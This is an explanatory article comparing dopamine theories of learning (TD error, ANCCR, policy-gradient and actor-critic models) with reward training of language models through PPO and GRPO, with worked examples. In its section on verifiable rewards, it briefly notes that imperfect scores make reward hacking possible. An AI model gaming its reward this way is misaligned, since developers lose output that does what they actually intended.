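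4. It converts the backward association, how often the cue precedes reward, into a forward prediction of how often reward follows the cue.
5. It combines the two directions and adjusts for other cues that already account for the reward. If the resulting link is strong enough, the cue becomes meaningful too, and the learner starts to look for *its* causes.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule:

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue precedes reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

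Suppose a tone sounds 50 times in an hour, sugar water follows it five times, and no other sugar water arrives. The tone precedes every reward, so the backward probability is 1. Multiplying this by the ratio of rewards to tones, 5/50, gives a forward probability of 0.1.

In ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event is meaningful enough for the animal to learn its causes. Such events include unexpected rewards and cues that have come to predict rewards, so in a simple task the theory predicts much the same dopamine bursts as TD learning. The 2022 experiments tested cases where the two theories' predictions differ. In one, mice received drops of sugar water at random times without a cue. The TD error at each drop should stay constant or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but the dopamine response grew with experience.

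A later paper from the same laboratory, *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, reports that dopamine ramps up towards a reward only when the gaps between trials are short. ANCCR can accommodate such an effect because its memory traces fade at a rate that depends on the time between rewards, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains. The usual TD explanation relies on how value rises within a trial, so it does not by itself predict that the gap between trials matters.

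### Uchida's objections

Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory ran several of the main TD experiments, replied in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*. He objects that the 2022 paper tested only simple versions of TD learning, and that versions with suitable parameters or modifications can explain some of its data. He adds that TD learning also works backward, since an error at the reward changes the value of earlier states. His first point is fair, but allowing such adjustments makes TD learning harder to refute.

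Uchida also argues that ANCCR doesn't explain some results that it should. The 2022 paper reported that ANCCR reproduced the brief rise in dopamine when mice were teleported forward in a virtual corridor, but Uchida's group found that the output of the paper's code did not match the recordings. Another result involves missing rewards. When a reward fails to arrive, dopamine dips more if the reward had a 90% chance of arriving than if it had a 10% chance. A prediction error has this property automatically, whereas ANCCR needs extra assumptions that Uchida considers somewhat arbitrary. The teleport result is the more serious of the two because it tests the subtraction at the core of TD learning and depends little on which version of TD learning a researcher chooses.

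### Extra rewards with and without warning

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed a task to separate forward from backward learning. Thirty mice learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time. Odour A came on 40% of trials, and another 40% were blank, with no odour or water. The experimenters then gave one group water without warning on 75% of the trials that had been blank. A second group got the same extra water, but only after a new odour, C.

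The extra water weakened the backward association equally in both groups, because A had preceded every reward and now preceded only half of them. If animals learn only by looking back from rewards to what preceded them, both groups should respond less to A by the same amount. But the mice licked less at A only when the extra water came without warning. The dopamine response to A fell sharply in that group and much less in the other.

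TD learning can explain the difference through the time between trials. The response to A depends on how much A improves on what the mouse already expected. If water can arrive at any moment, waiting has value, so A is less of an improvement. If odour C signals the extra water, the model assigns much of that value to C instead. But this result depends on how the model divides time into states. With no states between trials, a TD learner predicts no change in either group, and with a perfect clock it predicts a drop in both. Qian and colleagues found a hand-built set of states that worked, and neural networks trained with TD errors developed similar states on their own, which makes the choice of states look less arbitrary.

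In January 2026, Namboodiri's laboratory replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) that the mice may have generalised between odours. If some odour precedes every drop of water, a general association between odours and water survives and protects the specific association between odour A and water for a while. Unannounced water weakens both associations. In support, the laboratory notes that Qian's mice learned about the second odour unusually fast. The explanation is plausible, but it adds to ANCCR in the same way that TD theorists add to their own model.

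### Longer gaps, faster learning

ANCCR's most impressive success concerns the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained groups of thirsty mice with a brief tone followed by sugar water, varying only the gap between trials. The last column of the table below multiplies the gap by the number of pairings.

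| Gap between trials | Pairings before mice licked at the tone | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

For gaps between 30 seconds and 10 minutes, mice learned about ten times as much from each pairing when the gap was ten times longer. Mice given a tenth as many pairings over the same total time therefore learned about as much. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 pairings with one-minute gaps and 3.6 with ten-minute gaps. The rule failed for one-hour gaps, where it predicted learning after 1.3 pairings.

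Mice that got six rewards a day one minute apart learned slowly, even if they then spent another 55 minutes in the apparatus. So the mice with ten-minute gaps, which also got six a day, probably didn't learn from fewer rewards just because having so few made each one more exciting. To find out whether the gap between tones or between rewards mattered, Burke and colleagues kept the tones a minute apart and rewarded only half of them. The mice then needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as when every tone was rewarded. When only a tenth of the tones were rewarded, the dopamine response to the tone emerged after a median of five rewards, close to the four in the ten-minute group. This result is also a problem for theories in which learning depends on how much a cue tells the animal about when a reward will come, such as the one developed in *Learning depends on the information conveyed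 by temporal relationships between events*. According to Burke and colleagues, these theories predict that unrewarded trials do not change the number of rewards an animal needs.

ANCCR explains the rule through Bayes' rule. The learner updates the backward association only at rewards, but it tracks the overall rates of cues and rewards all the time. Using Bayes' rule to convert the backward association makes sense only if all these quantities cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each one must count ten times as much in the update.

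In ordinary TD learning, the learning rate is a free parameter, so nothing in the model makes it depend on the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues compared models using a score that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. ANCCR scored 347 and the best ordinary TD model scored 446. A TD model with ANCCR's learning-rate rule scored 353, although it still needed more training time when rewards were further apart. This is strong evidence that the learning rate depends on the time between rewards, but much weaker evidence that the brain doesn't compute TD errors.

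The half-rewarded mice provided a separate test. A TD learner should register a negative error at a missing reward as soon as the tone has gained value. But the dopamine response to the tone appeared after 25 unrewarded trials on average, while the dip at the missing reward appeared only after 107. Small dips are hard to detect, which could make the dip seem to appear later than it did, but the response to the tone had also reached 95% of its final size before the dip reached half of its final size. ANCCR predicts a delay because it treats a missing reward as an event only once the link between tone and reward is strong enough. The result gives some support to that assumption, which is part of ANCCR's account of dips, but it doesn't explain why dips are larger when the missing reward was more likely.

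### Erasing a memory with a reward

If a tone stops bringing food, animals stop responding to it, but they start again quickly when the food returns. A simple TD learner would have to relearn the tone's value from near zero, so TD theorists often assume that the animal infers a new hidden situation, or latent cause, and keeps its old values for when the old situation returns. In ANCCR, the animal updates the backward association only when rewards arrive, so a tone without rewards leaves that memory intact. The forward prediction still falls to zero because the reward rate does. Under ANCCR, rewards that come without the tone should erase the memory.

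Jeong and colleagues tested this in mice that had learned about two tones, A and B, each rewarded half the time. One group then heard A without reward, while another heard unrewarded A mixed with rewarded B. Both tones then went unrewarded for a while before the original training resumed. The first group responded to A again within a few trials. The second group relearned A about as slowly as in the original training, and 40% of those mice never relearned it. When the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons during B's rewards, the memory of A survived, so dopamine at one reward seems to control what the animal unlearns about a cue that was absent.

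One latent-cause model also predicted the difference between the first two groups, because hearing B could make a mouse think that the original situation still applied. Jeong and colleagues therefore played A alone without reward for five days, which should have led mice to infer a new situation and protect the memory, and only then played rewarded B. The mice still relearned A slowly. Latent-cause models predict fast relearning here, so this result challenges TD learning more directly than the spacing results, which a change in learning rate can largely explain.

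### The dispute in 2026

Dudhabhate and Costa wrote in May 2026 that the field is probably moving towards a new paradigm, in which researchers will either greatly improve the TD framework or abandon it. They think TD learning can't account for learning without any reward, or for dopamine's influence on how readily animals learn about a cue, as long as its errors concern only value. Costa helped produce some of the evidence for this view, just as Uchida and Namboodiri helped produce evidence for theirs. Uchida answered "no, at least not in its current form" when addressing whether ANCCR should replace TD learning.

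TD learning better explains how dopamine changes from moment to moment, as in the virtual corridor and in the accumbens circuit that Campbell and colleagues stimulated, while ANCCR better explains how much an animal learns from each reward and what it later forgets. A brain could compute a TD-like difference and still set its learning rate by the time between rewards, so a hybrid may fit best. Burke and colleagues lean against this view. They group ANCCR with the salience model of Kutlu and colleagues and with a model in which animals learn actions directly, because in all three dopamine adjusts the learning rate and does not signal a TD error.

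## Does the brain also learn actions directly, as policy-gradient methods do?

The dopamine evidence so far mostly concerns learning to predict. A brain that also adjusted its actions directly, as REINFORCE does, would resemble language models more than a brain that only learned values would. Synapses in the striatum have most of what a rule like REINFORCE needs, and a 2023 study of mice learning to lick for water found that such a rule describes their learning better than value learning does. But the study also suggests that dopamine sets how much a mouse learns from each attempt, not which way its behaviour changes. Much of the other evidence fits actor-critic learning, which uses predicted values to help train a policy.

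### Three factors at a synapse

In Donald Hebb's classic theory, a synapse (the contact between two neurons) gets stronger when both neurons are active together. A three-factor rule adds a condition. The joint activity only leaves a temporary mark, called an eligibility trace, and the synapse changes only if a third signal such as dopamine arrives before the trace fades. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, express this in two steps, which in simplified form are:

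change in trace = η × input × output − trace/τ

change in strength = trace × M

Here η is a learning rate, τ sets how slowly the trace fades, and M is the third signal, which can be positive or negative.

The link to REINFORCE is easiest to see in a single neuron whose firing counts as the action. Suppose the neuron fires with probability p, which a logistic function computes from its weighted inputs. Let y be 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient of the log-probability, for the connection from an input x, is then (y − p) × x, and the REINFORCE update becomes:

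change in strength = α × (G − b) × (y − p) × x

The three factors are the input, the output and the outcome compared with what the learner expected. Suppose an active input (x = 1) precedes a spike that had a 50% chance of occurring, and the reward is 1 against a baseline of 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the connection strengthens by 0.15, the same amount as the left button's score rose in the first section's example. The synapse needs only a trace of its own recent activity and one signal that dopamine could deliver to many synapses at once.

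Theorists expected the trace to last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds, roughly the time between starting a simple action and seeing its result. A much shorter trace would fade before the reward came, while a much longer one would make a baby who grasped its bottle on the third try learn almost as much from the two misses. In an experiment that Gerstner and colleagues review, Yagishita and colleagues measured when dopamine had to arrive to strengthen synapses in the nucleus accumbens. They activated single synapses, made the receiving neuron fire immediately afterwards, and repeated this pairing ten times within a second. They also stimulated dopamine fibres for 0.3 seconds at various times before, during or after the pairing. After 15 rounds, the synapses had grown if dopamine came during the pairing or up to about a second after it ended. Dopamine that came a second before the pairing began,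 or four seconds after it ended, had no effect.

*Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, a later paper from the same group, puts the window at about two seconds. The estimates differ partly because the original experiment counted delays from the start of the pairing, not its end. Work in living animals agrees fairly well. *Sensory Reinforced Corticostriatal Plasticity* reports that connections from the motor cortex to the striatum strengthened when a reinforcing stimulus came 0.25 or 1 second after the cortical signal, but not when it came 2 seconds after or 0.25 seconds before. *Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo* also reports strengthening at a delay of 1 second but not 2. That comparison is harder to interpret because the 1-second condition included a learned reward signal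 that the 2-second condition lacked.

### Where the match with REINFORCE ends

Gerstner and colleagues point out that TD algorithms also fit the three-factor framework, so a three-factor synapse is not evidence for policy learning in particular. If the output neuron represents a predicted value instead of an action, the rule trains a critic. Yagishita's measurements come from the accumbens, which standard actor-critic accounts treat as part of the critic. The timing experiments tested only whether the two neurons were active together, so they don't show that a synapse subtracts expected firing from actual firing, as the term y − p requires.

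The trace is also short. With τ at one second, only 2% of it remains after four seconds, whereas REINFORCE multiplies each action's gradient by the return that follows it, even if the reward comes an hour later. Traces last longer in some other regions, such as 5 to 10 seconds in parts of the cortex where noradrenaline is the third factor, but an animal that learns over longer delays still needs a learning signal that arrives before the trace fades. A dopamine burst at a cue that predicts reward would provide one, but such a burst depends on learned value, so the need to learn over long delays is an argument for a critic. The broadcast signal is another difference, since AI networks use backpropagation to calculate a separate correction for each connection.

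### A policy model of thirsty mice

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, studied thirsty mice that were new to the task. Each mouse, with its head held still, heard a half-second tone and got a drop of sweetened water one second after the tone ended. The water came whatever the mouse did, but over 800 trials the mice collected it steadily faster. They learned to prepare, for example by licking before the water came, and they also reacted faster once it arrived. Measures of preparation and reaction together accounted for 69% of the variation in collection time, compared with 51% for preparation alone and 46% for reaction alone.

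Coddington and colleagues fitted two models with equal numbers of adjustable parameters to the anticipatory licking of nine mice. The value model learned the value of the tone by TD. The policy model used a REINFORCE rule that adjusted the tendency to lick by comparing the latest reward-collection time with the recent average. The policy model fitted significantly better, and its fit depended less on the exact parameter settings. Some of this advantage may come from the choice of goal rather than the learning rule, because the value model learned from the reward and the policy model from the speed of collecting it.

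They then built a more detailed model called ACTR, for "adaptive rate, cost of performance to REINFORCE". In ACTR, a small neural network controls how likely a simulated mouse is to start licking. Collecting the water after t milliseconds earns a score of e^(−t/500), so a delay of 250 milliseconds scores 0.61 and a delay of one second scores 0.14. The model subtracts the performance it expected from this score to get a performance error. Leaving out a running average that the full rule also subtracts, it changes the network's internal connections by:

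change = β × η × trace × performance error

The dopamine-like signal is β, an always positive factor that multiplies the error but is not the error itself. It grows with the sensory response to the water and with how sharply the tendency to lick changes when the water arrives.

This signal closely resembled the dopamine that Coddington and colleagues recorded in the core of the accumbens. Unexpected water came to produce a larger response than expected water, even though ACTR never calculates a reward prediction error. This is plausibly because a mouse already licking has less behavior to change when the water comes. A smaller response to expected reward is therefore weaker evidence for TD learning than it seems. When the researchers changed the model so that the dopamine-like signal acted as the error itself, the simulated mice ended up performing much worse.

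### Learning rate or direction?

Among the nine mice, those with larger dopamine responses to water over the first 100 trials took longer to collect water 600 trials later (r = 0.81) and prepared less for it (r = −0.85). If the dopamine response to reward were the error that drives learning, these mice should have learned faster. Early responses also didn't predict how strongly dopamine would later respond to the tone. In ACTR, a strong reaction to the water itself interferes with learning to prepare for it, which would explain the pattern, but a correlation across nine mice can't establish the cause.

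Coddington and colleagues tested whether dopamine sets the learning rate or acts as the error by stimulating dopamine neurons at reward, on trials chosen by what the mouse had just done. Suppose a mouse's performance on one trial is 0.2 below what it expected. If dopamine sets the learning rate, doubling it changes the correction from −0.2 to −0.4, so the mouse moves further away from what it just did. If dopamine is the error, extra dopamine might add 0.3 and turn −0.2 into +0.1, so the mouse becomes more likely to repeat what it just did.

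Performance errors tend to be negative on trials with anticipatory licking, because a mouse that licks in advance already expects to collect the water quickly. They tend to be positive on other trials, because the mouse expects to be slow. If dopamine sets the learning rate, extra dopamine should therefore have opposite effects on the two kinds of trial, and extra dopamine after licking should *reduce* licking. Bursts that roughly doubled the natural response to the water had these effects. Coddington and colleagues also tried much larger bursts, and in a separate experiment they replaced the water with stimulation that followed a flash of light.

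| Stimulation | When it came | Mice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-sized, 0.15 seconds | With water, after anticipatory licking | 5 | Less anticipatory licking |
| Reward-sized, 0.15 seconds | With water, after no anticipatory licking | 6 | More anticipatory licking |
| Several times larger, 0.5 seconds | With water, after anticipatory licking | 4 | More anticipatory licking |
| Reward-sized, 0.15 seconds | After a flash of light, without water | 10 | No dopamine response to the flash |
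| Several times larger, 0.5 seconds | After a flash of light, without water | 7 | Dopamine response to the flash |

Licking differed clearly between the first two groups (p = 0.002), and the dopamine response to the tone differed in the same direction. The same contingency had opposite effects on licking depending on the size of the stimulation, which would not be expected if dopamine were purely a rate signal or purely an error signal. Coddington and colleagues could reproduce the large-stimulation results only by assuming that oversized bursts also push the error upwards. Even then, the results did not fully match TD learning, because dopamine did not dip when they left out the large stimulation that the flash had come to predict.

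This matters for older studies such as the unblocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, who stimulated dopamine neurons for a full second, whereas natural bursts at reward last 0.2 seconds or less. Such long stimulation may show what dopamine can teach in large amounts, rather than what it normally teaches. But duration alone doesn't tell us how much dopamine those rats released, and two other results limit the argument. First, Campbell and colleagues also used reward-sized stimulation and still produced a small burst at the predictive odour, so the ten mice that got reward-sized bursts after a flash might have had a response too small to detect. Second, if dopamine only multiplies an error, silencing dopamine neurons during a fully expected reward, when the error is zero, should change nothing. But in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, this silencing made rats respond less to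 a cue.

Extra dopamine at the tone did not immediately change how often the five mice tested by Coddington and colleagues licked. The mice licked 2.3 times a second with or without it. This is evidence against the idea that brief dopamine bursts directly drive behaviour. Amphetamine did raise rats' lever pressing for sugar in Wyvell and Berridge's study, but it acts for much longer than a brief burst.

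### Repeating what worked before

Dopamine could also train actions without any information about reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action in the current situation. If a mouse turns left after predicting a left turn with probability 0.5, the error is 0.5. Once the habit is strong and the probability is 0.9, the error is 0.1.

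This is the 1 − p that appears in the policy gradient when the learner takes the action, but without the reward that normally multiplies it. A system that learned only this way would treat every outcome as equally good. If it began by choosing left and right equally often, the updates toward left and right would cancel on average, so it could drift into a habit but could not learn which action brings more reward.

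In the experiment, mice heard a burst of tones and went to a left or right port depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when they moved towards the side opposite the recording site, but responded little to reward. The rise got smaller as the mice learned the task, and was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice for the same sound last time. In six mice, the response to the movement grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Changes in speed and turning didn't explain the decline over training, and neither the size of the reward nor the predicted value of the action affected the response.

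Stimulating this dopamine on one side of the brain as mice made their choice gradually biased them towards the port on the opposite side. As expected of a teaching signal, the bias built up over trials and did not appear on the stimulated trial. Stimulation at the outcome had no such effect, and the mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received it. This last result is hard to reconcile with the threat signals that others have found in the tail, and that were also present in these mice. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the teaching and threat signals.

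The paper's model combines an actor-critic, which learns from reward, with a system that learns from action prediction errors. The second system performs at chance on its own. Together they learn faster than the actor-critic alone, because once the actor-critic starts choosing correctly, the second system reinforces those choices. The model also predicts that control should gradually pass to the tail of the striatum. In eight mice, silencing neurons there had little effect early in training and a growing effect once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time. The tail thus seems to store actions that were first learned from reward elsewhere in the brain. This is direct learning of actions, but policy-gradient updates also depend on whether the action led to reward.

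### Learning from actions the striatum did not choose

The two main types of striatal neuron create a problem for any simple policy rule. D1 neurons promote actions and D2 neurons suppress them. Inputs to D1 neurons strengthen when dopamine rises, and inputs to D2 neurons strengthen when it falls. In the usual picture, choosing action A involves D1 neurons that promote A and D2 neurons that suppress action B. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025) show in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* that a bad outcome would then make A more likely, because the fall in dopamine strengthens inputs to the active D2 neurons, which suppress B even more next time.

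They propose that once the brain has selected an action, the striatum receives a copy of the command, which activates both the D1 neurons that promote that action and the D2 neurons that suppress it. In the simplest version of the model, with D1 and D2 standing for the activity of those two groups and δ for the change in dopamine:

change in (D1 − D2) ∝ δ × (D1 + D2)

The difference on the left controls how likely the action is, and the sum on the right controls how much the synapses learn about it. The copied command raises the activity of both types equally, so it aids learning without affecting the choice. Recordings from freely moving mice fit this account. Just before a movement, the D1 neurons associated with it were above their baseline activity and the matching D2 neurons were below theirs. Once the movement began, both became more active. Most mice provided recordings of only one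 type, but four mice with recordings of both showed the same pattern.

The copied command also allows off-policy learning, in which a learner improves its own policy using actions that something else chose. The motor cortex, for instance, can drive a movement that the striatum did not favour. A standard TD error is poorly suited to this. If the cortex guides an animal to the right answer 90% of the time and a correct answer pays 1, the state comes to have a value of 0.9. A success then produces an error of only 0.1, although the striatum may have learned nothing yet about which action earned the reward. Lindsey and colleagues use the error from an algorithm called Q-learning instead. Without discounting, it is:

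δ = r + V(next state) − Q(previous state, action taken)

Q is the value of taking a particular action in a particular state, so an error computed from Q depends on what the animal did. In dopamine recordings from the outer part of the upper striatum, this error was better than the standard TD error at predicting which movements tended to follow one another. The test is rather indirect, because the mice moved spontaneously and got no rewards. If the model is right, the striatum differs from basic policy-gradient methods, which learn from their own policy's actions and do not need stored action values.

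### Practising a song

Songbirds learn to sing without anyone rewarding them. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises alone until his own matches it. *Correctness is its own reward* treats this as reinforcement learning with an internal reward function, meaning the bird's brain scores each attempt against the song it remembers.

Experimenters can create apparent mistakes by playing a distorted sound while a bird sings. *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain* reports that dopamine neurons then respond as if they signal an error in the performance. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that fewer than 15% of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area connect to the vocal motor system, but these are the ones that carry the song error. Most of those connected to other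 parts of the motor system carry no information about singing. Birds change their pitch to avoid triggering the noise while they sing, but can come to prefer a perch where they hear it, so the noise is not simply unpleasant.

Practice of this kind looks a lot like policy search, in which a learner varies its actions and keeps the variations that score well. In one such model, described by Lindsey and colleagues, a brain area that adds variation to the song sends copies of its commands to the bird's equivalent of the striatum, which learns which commands led to better singing. If dopamine supplies the score, it determines the direction in which the song changes, whereas Coddington and colleagues found that it sets the learning rate in mice. They acknowledge that the songbird results point towards an error signal. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation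 in Songbirds* supports a causal role for dopamine in correcting mistakes, although the depletion may also have reduced the birds' effort.

The most recent evidence seems to fit TD learning better. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (Xiao and Roberts, 2026) found that increases in dopamine shift from later parts of a song sequence to its start as the song matures, much as a TD error moves towards the earliest predictor of reward. Suppressing dopamine at those moments made adult birds' songs gradually deteriorate.

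### Can a learner do without value?

In *Value-free reinforcement learning* (2021), Bennett, Niv and Langdon argue that policy-gradient models explain many findings about choice more simply than models that compare learned values. Hayden and Niv describe evidence from people in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021). In a 2011 experiment by Li and Daw, participants chose between two options and then saw the payoffs of both. Their choices and brain activity suggested that they learned a relative preference, strengthening it for one option while weakening it for the other, and did not track how much each was worth.

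In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When offered the worse winning option and the better losing option together, they tended to choose the losing one, even though it was worth less. For example, if the winning option pays 1 on a quarter of trials and the losing option loses 1 on a quarter of trials, their average values are 0.25 and −0.25. A policy learner would make this mistake because it had learned to avoid the first option and pick the second. But a value learner that judges each outcome relative to the average for its pair would make the same mistake, so the result is weaker evidence for policy learning than it first appears.

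Hayden and Niv mainly argue against the economist's notion of value, a single scale on which the brain could compare apples with oranges. They explicitly distinguish it from the expected future reward that TD learning estimates, so their argument could be right without the dopamine theory being wrong.

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy-gradient methods still need values to learn, even though they don't need them to act, because the update multiplies each action's gradient by how good the action turned out to be. In REINFORCE, this number is the return, a single sample of the action's value. Experiments often use bandit tasks, which hide this role of value because each choice is rewarded immediately and has no effect on later choices, so reward and value are the same. But if a rat could eat one pellet now or walk past it to reach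 five, it would never learn to walk past if it learned only from immediate reward. REINFORCE also requires the learner to remember everything it did until the return is known, so a policy model with fewer parameters isn't necessarily simpler for a brain to run.

Fox and Loewenstein are right that dropping stored action values doesn't remove value from the theory. But a return that a learner measures after the outcome and then discards couldn't make dopamine neurons fire at a cue. That requires a prediction that exists before the outcome. Fox and Loewenstein suggest it would be more useful to ask whether animals bootstrap or wait for the outcome. The gradual shift that Amo and colleagues recorded is evidence for bootstrapping.

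An actor-critic can accommodate both sides. In the basic form of Jaskir and Frank's model, a critic learns values and calculates a reward prediction error δ, which trains two sets of action weights:

G ← G + α × G × δ

N ← N − α × N × δ

The G weights represent the D1 pathway and the N weights the D2 pathway, and the difference between them drives choice. Neither set of weights stores an action's expected reward. Hayden and Niv make the same point about actor-critics in general. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up always choosing the third, and its weights won't show that the fourth is just as good. Since an actor-critic learns preferences directly and also has a critic, signs that people or animals learn preferences directly are not evidence against a critic.

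The effect of reward-sized dopamine stimulation in Coddington's mice is harder to explain with actor-critic accounts. In a standard actor-critic, a dopamine burst strengthens whatever the animal has just done, so mice that got extra dopamine after licking should have licked more, but they licked less. That result comes from five mice in a task where licking early didn't earn the water but only let them collect it faster. It would be stronger evidence if it held in larger groups and in tasks where the animal has to act to be rewarded.

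## Where does a prediction error appear in the training of language models?

When developers train a language model on reward, they usually subtract an expected reward from the reward each answer earned. The result looks like a reward prediction error. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a trained critic supplies the expectation, and the policy's updates can include TD errors. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most developers of open models adopted in 2025, the expectation is the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. Subtracting this average mainly reduces noise, whereas in TD learning the error determines what the learner learns to predict. Some developers have since begun using critics again for long tasks, so the amount of TD learning in a language model's training varies between developers and can depend on a single setting.

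### From prompt to reward

Before reward training, a language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Reward training treats the model as a policy. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes the task in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is always the current state with that token added. The episode ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer.

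The reward normally comes only at the end. The prompt corresponds to the light in the monkey experiments and the score to the juice, but the model may take thousands of actions between them.

The score can come from people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is a logistic function of A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read.

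For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic check instead, an approach called training on verifiable rewards. A program compares the final answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and the reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Either kind of score can differ from what the developers want, which makes reward hacking possible.

Many developers also subtract a penalty when the model's token probabilities drift far from those of the model they started with. This adds small negative rewards during the response. The examples below leave out the penalty.

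### PPO and its critic

John Schulman and colleagues published PPO in 2017, and it became the standard method for early RLHF. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model or automatic check scores each finished answer.
3. The critic, a second trained network, estimates the reward to expect at every token.
4. The training program combines the scores and estimates into an advantage for each token.
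5. It makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, then adjusts the critic to improve its predictions.

The reward model and the critic both turn text into a number. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that developers keep the reward model fixed during training so that the goal stays the same. But the critic has to keep changing, because it predicts the reward for a half-written answer, which depends on how well the current policy would finish it.

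PPO also limits how far each update can go. It divides a token's new probability by its probability when the policy generated the answer. Once this ratio passes a boundary, often set at 1.2 for tokens with positive advantages, raising it further no longer improves the training objective. For a token that started at 0.5, the boundary is therefore 0.6. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, point out that for a token that started at 0.001, the same rule sets the boundary at 0.0012, although a rise of that size barely changes the model's behaviour.

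The TD error enters in step 4, through a formula called generalised advantage estimation. The training program first calculates the usual TD error, δₜ, for each token, and then adds up the errors from that token to the end of the answer, giving later errors less weight:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ discounts later rewards, as before, and λ, a second factor between 0 and 1, discounts later errors. Developers of language models commonly set γ to 1.

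Suppose a model writes an answer of four tokens, and the answer receives a reward of 1. The critic predicted the reward once before each token, and its predictions were 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8.

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | TD error (the advantage if λ = 0) | Advantage if λ = 0.5 | Advantage if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
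| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The critic's prediction fell after the second token. If λ is 0, training makes that token less likely, even though the answer turned out to be correct. If λ is 1, training makes it more likely.

The last column follows a simple rule. With both discount factors at 1, the advantage of the first token is:

(0.6 − 0.4) + (0.3 − 0.6) + (0.8 − 0.3) + (1 − 0.8) = 1 − 0.4

Every prediction after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. In general,

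Aₜ = R − V(sₜ)

where R is the final reward and V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction before the token. This is a reward prediction error in the ordinary sense, but no later prediction remains in it, so the policy update involves no bootstrapping. It is REINFORCE with a learned baseline, plus PPO's limit on the size of each change.

The critic's training has a separate λ. If that is also 1, the critic learns to predict the final reward directly from finished answers, which makes it a Monte Carlo learner. PPO with these settings does no TD learning, even if the program calculates TD errors as an intermediate step.

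### GRPO and the average of a group

A critic is expensive. It is often as large as the policy, so training it roughly doubles the memory needed. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, which does without one. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

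Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
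|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

Rare outcomes have the largest advantages, just as surprising outcomes produce the largest responses in the dopamine experiments. When all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This resembles blocking and the lack of a dopamine response to fully predicted juice.

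But GRPO calculates the group mean directly from the current rewards instead of learning to predict it. The monkeys' dopamine response to juice disappeared only after days of training. When a language model gets a new problem right eight times out of eight, the difference between each reward and the mean is zero from the start, because the mean comes from those same eight rewards. The training program also can't calculate the mean until it has scored the answers, so GRPO has nothing that could correspond to the dopamine burst at the light, which came before the juice.

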